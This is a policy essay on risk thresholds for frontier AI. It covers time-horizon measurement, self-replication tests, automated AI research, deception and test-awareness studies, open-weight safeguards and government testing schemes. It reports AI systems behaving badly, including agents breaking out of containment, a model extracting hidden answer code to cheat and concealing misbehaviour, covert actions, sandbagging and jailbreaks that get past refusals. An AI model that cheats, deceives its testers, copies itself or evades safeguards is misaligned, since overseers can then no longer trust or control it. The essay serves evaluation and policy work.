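AI-enabled biological tools need tests of their own. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee and RAND colleagues (2026) propose "if-then" rules that link specific hazardous abilities to specific policy responses. They say that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. A regulator would have to decide which functions are hazardous and test only the tools that perform them, because testing every small model in biology would be impossible.

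The regulator should also test general models with specialised tools attached. A protein design tool is of little use to someone who can't operate it or interpret its output, but a language model may do both for them. If the regulator tests the model and the tool separately, it could clear each one and miss what a person could do with both.

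## Testing for autonomous behaviour and deception

Tests for hacking and biological weapons mostly measure what a person could do with a model's help. A model can also do damage that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

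The risk from autonomous behaviour depends on both what a model can do alone and what it tends to do. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts to copy itself to a rented server, but makes an attempt only once in 10,000 tasks. If people give it a million tasks a day, it succeeds 40 times. A model with half the ability that tried ten times as often would succeed 200 times. A capability test measures the success rate, but the attempt rate is much harder to measure because it can change with the model's instructions and with every round of training.

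### How long a task a model can finish

The usual measure of what a model can do alone is the time horizon, which AISI also uses for hacking. METR calculates it from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sets the length of most tasks by averaging the times of skilled professionals who complete them. Each model attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

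The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k). Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. In May 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for a 50 percent chance and 1.5 hours for an 80 percent chance, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures imply a k of two-thirds. On the same curve, a model would finish a 40-hour task 31 percent of the time, but would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. (METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.)

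A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in 12 hours, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and the people timed on them are new to the work, as a contractor would be.

Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March, she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and calls her forecasts much too conservative. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6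 months.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the version of the test it introduced in January (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes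 to 5 hours.

Cheating can strongly affect test results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it scores the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
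|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

A law with a 40-hour threshold would cover Sol under two of these methods but not under the usual one. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

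Models do much worse on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of the length of tasks models can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use them. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks models complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some of the gap may come from staff asking for things that nobody could do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, and none met its standard for employees. A regulator shouldn't treat a 40-hour horizon as evidence that a model can replace a person for a week.

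### Acquiring resources and making copies

A model that can finish long tasks might be able to keep itself running without anyone's permission. It would need money or computing power, a copy of its own weights, and a computer that its developer doesn't control.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests that AISI built for these skills. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families and cover obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, starting a copy on another machine and keeping it running for a long time. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when given the hardest version of each. The models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks and with building copies that would last.

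This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. Passing the tasks separately doesn't show that a model can do them in sequence. A model with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, and no second tries, would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

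AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) later gave success rates above 60 percent for two leading models, but judged them unlikely to succeed under real conditions. AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously. The evidence at that point therefore showed that models were becoming more able to copy themselves, but not that they were becoming more inclined to do so.

The time horizon can serve as a rough substitute for such tests. In late 2025 METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of "rogue replication", partly because its horizon was only about 2 hours 40 minutes. A work-week horizon is about 15 times as long, so METR's reasoning doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026.

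### Automating AI research

AI companies worry more about models that can do AI research, since each model could help build a better successor faster than people could check the results. Testers look for this ability by giving models research tasks or measuring how much faster researchers work with their help.

METR's tests include a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a set of philosophical arguments for the model to rate. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days and used five tasks. It was assessing whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, not whether the model complied with any particular company threshold.

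Models do best on research tasks with answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A model that can carry out experiments but can't choose good ones would speed up research without replacing researchers.

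Evaluators are even running out of sufficiently hard tasks with checkable answers. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) called the next version, Mythos 5.2, a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These conclusions are also expert judgements, based largely on the developer's own data.

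Measuring researchers' speed avoids some of these problems. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 while trying to make a training program run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either would speed up research as a whole.

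METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic as a whole company, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

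### Which abilities serve as thresholds

Of these abilities, AI research is the one that developers most clearly use as a threshold. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical for AI self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company sustain, for several months, a pace at which a generation's progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol met this standard.

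Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of its pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

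METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, because it means nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Whether a company crosses a speed threshold also depends on its staff, its chips and how well it uses both, not just on the model. A small developer could publish a model without speeding up its own work, and a larger company could then download it and double its pace.

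The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

No leading developer appears to treat a particular time horizon as a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists self-copying among the abilities the company studies, but sets no level at which duties begin. The Chinese *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* does set red lines for loss of control in general.

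### How testers look for deception

Deception tests need a record of the truth to compare with the model's answers. To test whether a model misreports its actions, testers give it a task, log every step, and then ask what it did. If the model reports that a check passed but the log shows that the model skipped it, the report is false. A false report may be a mistake rather than deception, so testers often read the model's written reasoning as well to decide which it was.

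To test whether a model's hidden goal can be found, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who didn't know what the goal was, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. With only four teams, the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement, and a goal that researchers put in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

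Other tests measure how often a model deceives when a situation gives it a reason to. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that a user would want. They used 26 tests with more than 180 scenarios, none of which appeared in the training they were evaluating. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time. After the researchers trained it to read and reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4 percent.

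Some of this thirtyfold fall in covert actions could reflect better behaviour during tests rather than in general. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning mentioned a test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness was part of the cause.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is less tidy because some of it comes from real use. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model had concealed misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about how its tests worked. METR was nevertheless partly reassured because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. If later models misbehaved much less often, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected misbehaviour could mean either that a model is more honest or that its dishonesty is harder to detect.

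### What test awareness does to a score

Models may recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better or perform worse than they otherwise would.

For a rule based on scores, the main consequence is that a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. A model that deceives its testers has shown that it can deceive, whatever it believed about the situation. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful tendency, and a test catches nine in ten of those. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But if half of the harmful models recognise the test and behave well, a clean result lowers it only to about 6 percent.

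The same problem affects capability thresholds. A model that deliberately failed on some of the 40 simulated networks in the blackout example would score below the threshold, and adding more networks wouldn't help. A regulator would need evidence that a low score reflects low ability. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Training the model further on the tested task probably helps too, because it rewards the model for succeeding.

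A law could require this kind of evidence whenever a developer relies on a low score. The evidence would be easier to get for an open model, because anyone can see all the text the model produces and examine its inner workings. Testers of a closed model depend on what the company lets them see.

### Whether a tendency can be a threshold

Suppose a law applied extra duties to any model that deceived its users in more than 1 percent of tests. Before its anti-deception training, o3 would have been far over this limit, and afterwards it would have been below it, with much the same abilities. This could be a reasonable outcome for a closed model, because the law would give the company a reason to improve the model, and the company could make sure that customers got the improved version.

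But training can also change a model's tendencies by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, which the original almost never did. A customer who trains a model for one narrow purpose could therefore push it past a threshold without knowing.

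METR believes that the wording of a task and the setup around the model can also affect how often it cheats. A developer could pass a test by adding a sentence about honesty to the model's instructions, and a user could then leave that sentence out. A threshold would have to specify the instructions, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves under different ones.

Rare behaviour also takes many tests to rule out. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, the true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no bad behaviour. At that rate, a popular model given a million tasks a day might still misbehave 100 times a day.

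Anyone can retrain an open model and change its instructions. The measured rate of a behaviour therefore applies only to the original model, and there may be thousands of altered versions, each with its own rate.

This makes a tendency a poor trigger for a rule that covers both kinds of model. A regulator could instead set the threshold by what a model could do if it acted against its users, including how well it could deceive them. Google DeepMind took this approach in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, which set provisional levels for a model's ability to understand its own situation and act unnoticed, up to the point where the company could no longer rule out that the model might significantly undermine human control. That standard doesn't depend on how often the model tries to undermine control, so an honest model would cross it along with an equally capable dishonest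 one. This seems right for an open model because someone else can make it dishonest.

A model's tendencies could still count after it crosses the capability threshold. A company that runs its own model could get credit for low rates of deception if it kept measuring them in real use. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report individual incidents in which a model deceives them to undermine their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

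### Whether open weights make loss of control more likely

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 leaves loss of control out of its list of risks from open models. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this risk worse than keeping them private. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. (The red lines they adopt do cover loss of control, so they don't treat open models as free of the risk.)

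There is a good case for their position. In hacking, at least, the best open models are several months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous new ability will probably appear first in a model that a company is running privately. That model may have access to the company's code and computers, and outsiders may not know it exists. Publishing a model's weights also lets independent researchers look for problems the developer missed. In the study of hidden goals, the only team without the weights was the one that failed. But the successful teams also had the training data, which most developers of open models don't release, so an outsider with only the weights might do worse.

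The contrary view starts from the fact that nobody can collect the missing evidence. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't observe how people use a model after they publish it. METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the model inside the company. If a downloaded model concealed what it was doing on a private server, there might be nobody to notice and report it.

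Two of the framework's accident risks, neither of which requires a malicious user, are also relevant to loss of control. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training, and a flaw in a popular open model can spread to the many products built on it. Tse and colleagues mention an ability to game monitoring after release as one such flaw.

Open weights also remove one of the obstacles that RepliBench tests. A closed model would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems before it could run elsewhere, while an open model's weights are already available to download. In the example of four stages with a 60 percent chance each, removing that stage raises the chance of completing the whole sequence from 13 to about 22 percent. Someone could also run an open model with instructions to earn money and keep itself running. The authorities would then have to find each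 machine running it.

Tse and colleagues are probably right that the evidence so far doesn't show a higher risk from open models. But that is a weak reason to leave loss of control out of pre-release tests, because an open model can't be withdrawn if evidence of risk emerges after its release. A regulator could run the same tests on open and closed models, measuring how well they complete long tasks, copy themselves and do AI research.

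## What developers must do when a model crosses the line

Suppose that Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta hosts, and Muse Spark 1.2, which it publishes, both get through more than half of the 40 simulated networks from the blackout example. Under a single threshold, both models cross the line, and the law must then state what Meta has to do for each.

Companies and governments usually choose from the same few duties for developers: adding safeguards, protecting the weights from theft, letting outsiders review their work, giving access to a small group first, and delaying or canceling the release if the risk is still too high. Publishing the weights changes most of these duties.

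| Duty | If the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse | Can improve refusals for every customer | Can offer a better version, but users can keep the old one or strip its refusals |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
| Monitor users and close accounts | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
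| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | No longer has a purpose |
| Allow outside review | Yes, if the developer grants access | Yes, and anyone can examine the weights |
| Widen access in stages | Yes, and can narrow it again | Only before publication |
| Delay or refuse release | Yes, and can also withdraw the model | Only before publication |

Only outside review gets easier after publication. A developer that plans to publish therefore has to do nearly all of its work beforehand.

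### Ordering a method or a result

Meta can't monitor everyone who runs Muse Spark 1.2, so a law that required this would in effect ban open release above the threshold. If the law covered only customers of Meta's own service, Meta could obey and still publish the model, but a criminal would download it and avoid the service.

A legislature could require a result instead. In the blackout example, a moderately skilled group without AI had about a 2.9 percent chance of success. The law could require that a model, with its developer's protections in place, not raise that chance above 6 percent. Meta might keep Muse Spark 1.1 under the limit with filters and account checks. For Muse Spark 1.2, it could leave hacking exercises out of the training, or hold back the weights until power companies had fixed the flaws the model can find.

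The difficulty is that somebody has to estimate the result. They can correct a bad estimate later if the model is hosted, but for an open model they have to get it right before publication and allow for the versions that other people will make. Like a monitoring order, this duty prevents publication if no protection is good enough. But it would allow an open model its developer had made safe by some new method, which a monitoring order would still forbid.

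### Protections that stay in the weights

The most durable protection may be to keep a model from learning the dangerous subject, which developers can attempt by filtering its training text.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. To save computing, they first used a list of suspect terms to pick out documents that might be a problem, then used a small model trained to classify text to judge those documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, according to a later review by Casper and colleagues that shares several authors with the study. It also removed many harmless documents.

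Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subjects that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without hurting performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training.

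That is a large improvement, but the attack needed little computing. It took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the usual rule of thumb (weights times tokens times six), which a chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish in about three and a half hours at full speed. Collecting the text would probably be harder than paying for the chip. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show that filtering would stop such an attacker.

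The study also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information from outside sources, such as a search tool. A model that was never trained on text about a virus can still explain a paper about it if the user supplies the paper. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find, and it may help less as models get better at working from unfamiliar documents.

Other evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues note that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They think filtering can work when it removes a whole field of science, but it has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as toxic language. The dangerous knowledge in hacking is closely tied to what defenders need.

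Some dangerous skills also come from a later stage of training. Z.AI built its open model GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to the training that followed. That training more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get towards exploiting flaws in Chrome. Filtering the base model's training text wouldn't have addressed those gains directly, so Z.AI would have had to change the exercises used in the later training.

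Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge, which is harder. In one approach, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Ideally, removing the safeguard would then take almost as much work as training a new model.

As of 2026, no one has come close to doing this reliably. Tse and colleagues report that attackers can often undo current methods with a few steps of fine-tuning. Methods meant to make a model forget a subject tend to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best ones. Tests can also make these safeguards look more durable than they are.

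One newer idea is to put dangerous skills in a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Another is to encrypt the weights so that they run only with an authorised key, though nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model.

Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them expensive. A regulator could credit a safeguard according to how much it costs to remove. A safeguard that can be removed for $200, as in the Llama 2 case, deserves almost no credit. If removal cost $5 million, the safeguard would stop most criminals, but only until someone who could afford it published the altered model.

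### The green, yellow and red zones

Because few protections still work after a model is published, Tse and colleagues focus on the decision to release it. Their three zones depend on how much risk remains after the developer has done what it can to reduce it.

A model belongs in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and any versions people may make from it, including versions altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. The developer can publish the weights but must still follow basic safety practices, document the model and watch for reports of harm.

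In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give it to vetted researchers, approve users for particular purposes, or offer it through its own service while deciding whether to release the weights.

A model that crosses a red line goes into the red zone, and the developer suspends its release until it has evaluated the model again. If the developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it can't reverse the release. Others then have to respond. For example, hosting sites can remove copies, and defenders can repair the systems at risk.

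A closed model can stay in the yellow zone for years behind identity checks and filters, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these measures depend on controlling access, which a developer gives up when it publishes a model. So a yellow model must stay restricted until it becomes green. That could happen if defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, tests show less danger than the developer feared, or the developer retrains it. If none of these happens, delaying publication only postpones the risk.

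The zones would also need sharper boundaries before a legislature could use them. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the model, its possible misusers, its setting and society's defences, and they accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that wants to publish its model has a reason to classify it as green.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

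Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release, in which security partners get access first, a hosted service follows and the weights are released last. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, co-wrote the framework, so the example is partly a company's description of its own conduct. The release also came before the framework, so the framework can't have governed it.

Z.AI announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It had trained the model on hacking tasks deliberately, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though the model card says the ability grew "faster than we expected". Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety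 as its reason for delaying weights before. (Concordia AI is the framework's other author.)

The weights were released last. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates their release to August 25, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, to August 28, so the delay lasted 11 to 14 days.

The order of the earlier steps is less clear. Some partners seem to have had the model before the launch. By then, universities and Chinese security firms had worked with it and found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But SiliconANGLE reported at launch that the model was already available to subscribers, and the cheapest subscription cost $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter The Batch. Ordinary customers could therefore use the model, behind Z.AI's safeguards, while the company was still finishing its security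 checks.

The same article reports that Z.AI had released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still due. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times, according to noze. A regulator would have to test the smaller version separately, because delaying the main model achieves little if a model with similar skills is already public.

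It is also hard to tell what the two weeks accomplished. The model card gives hacking scores, but no safety evaluation results and no results for a version of the model with its refusals removed. Without those results, outsiders can't judge whether GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone when Z.AI published it.

Z.AI told Reuters that it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and that it planned to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after publication. The licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to undergo a Z.AI security review if they sell access to the model, but noze observes that it works much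 like an ordinary permissive licence for everyone else.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and their tests don't show how Claude would hold up against better attacks. Still, the result means that an attacker can misuse GLM-5.3 without knowing how to fine-tune it.

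Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by October 6, more than a month after its publication. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but attackers rarely announce which model they used, and nobody monitors private copies. The model also needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, which rules out most home computers, although an attacker could rent a bigger machine.

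Two weeks was probably too short to help defenders much. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a fix each month, as assumed earlier, about 71 percent would still be vulnerable after two weeks, even if every fix was ready on the first day. After five months, about 3 percent would remain exposed. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar abilities became available to attackers about five months later. To protect people, a regulator should base the length of staged access on how fast they install fixes.

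### What closed developers owe

If testers examine every model without its safeguards, a closed model that crosses the line is as dangerous as an open one with the same score. Its developer should be allowed to offer it to the public only after showing that the safeguards stop misuse and that nobody else has the weights.

Closed developers can give customers different levels of access. Anthropic designed the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as requests to write ransomware, sabotage industrial equipment or evade security software. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen describe as the same model without the cyber safeguards. An open developer can't maintain this arrangement, because people who download the version with safeguards can turn it into something like the version without them.

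But filters can also fail. SecureWorld's *Alert* refers to a "jailbreak-and-shutdown sequence" at Anthropic in June 2026, when a US export-control order suspended access even for the company's own foreign employees. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A developer's assurance that it has filters therefore shouldn't be enough. A law could require outside experts to attack the safeguards with the same access a customer has, for a stated number of hours, and to repeat the test after major updates.

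A developer can repair a failed safeguard on a model it hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and that OpenAI could not have recalled.

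Suppose attackers find a new way past a hosted model's safeguards every two months, and the developer takes ten days to close each one. Attackers can misuse the model on about 60 days a year. With an open model, the first method that works keeps working on every existing copy. This difference is a strong reason to demand more of an open model's safeguards before release. There is also reason to require closed developers to look for failures, since they can fix only the ones they know about.

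The developer can't repair stolen weights either. If the thief publishes them, the developer is in much the same position as one that published its weights on purpose, except that nobody has prepared for the release.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways an attacker could steal weights and describes five levels of security. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. A law could require a higher level as a model's dangerous abilities grow, since a foreign intelligence service has little interest in a model that can help only novices.

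Because model weights are such large files, a company can slow their theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Two terabytes of weights can be copied out over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. At one megabyte a second, which is enough to send text answers to a few thousand customers at once, the same theft takes 23 days, giving the company a much better chance of noticing. The cap doesn't stop an employee with access from copying the weights onto a drive, so the company also has to restrict who can reach them.

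Until it publishes a model's weights, an open developer needs the same protection against theft as a closed developer. After that, it no longer has to pay for this protection. If somebody had stolen GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when Z.AI was holding back the weights, the staged release would have ended early.

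## The US government's testing scheme and its exemption for open models

The United States has mostly asked AI companies to take on duties like these without legally requiring them to. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created the main scheme, which is voluntary testing of the most capable models before release.

### What the June order provides

The testing part of the order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology can't qualify as a "covered frontier model". Trump gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark and determine the threshold for that label. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean setting the threshold or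 deciding that a particular model has crossed it. The order gives nobody else the job of designating models, so the director probably does both.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can help to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before the limited release, which may itself come well before the public one. (Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis. The firm also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.)

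This sequence resembles Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. It would suit an open model well, because every step comes before the weights are public.

The order also rules out using these provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because he cited no statute that allows it and Congress hadn't passed one.

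### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework was still seven weeks from completion, so officials used export controls, which restrict what companies may share with foreigners. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

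The directive didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that nobody had yet found a method that defeated them broadly. This account comes from a company defending its product, but the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

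The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In June the administration also pushed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had approved. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval for a public launch, which the company scheduled for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

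The official described the order correctly, but companies also have to consider what else the government can do. Industry executives have said that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged afterwards (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). Critics on the left and right go further. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime. They are mostly right about the largest closed developers. Companies face no legal penalty for declining a test, but after June they all knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market within hours.

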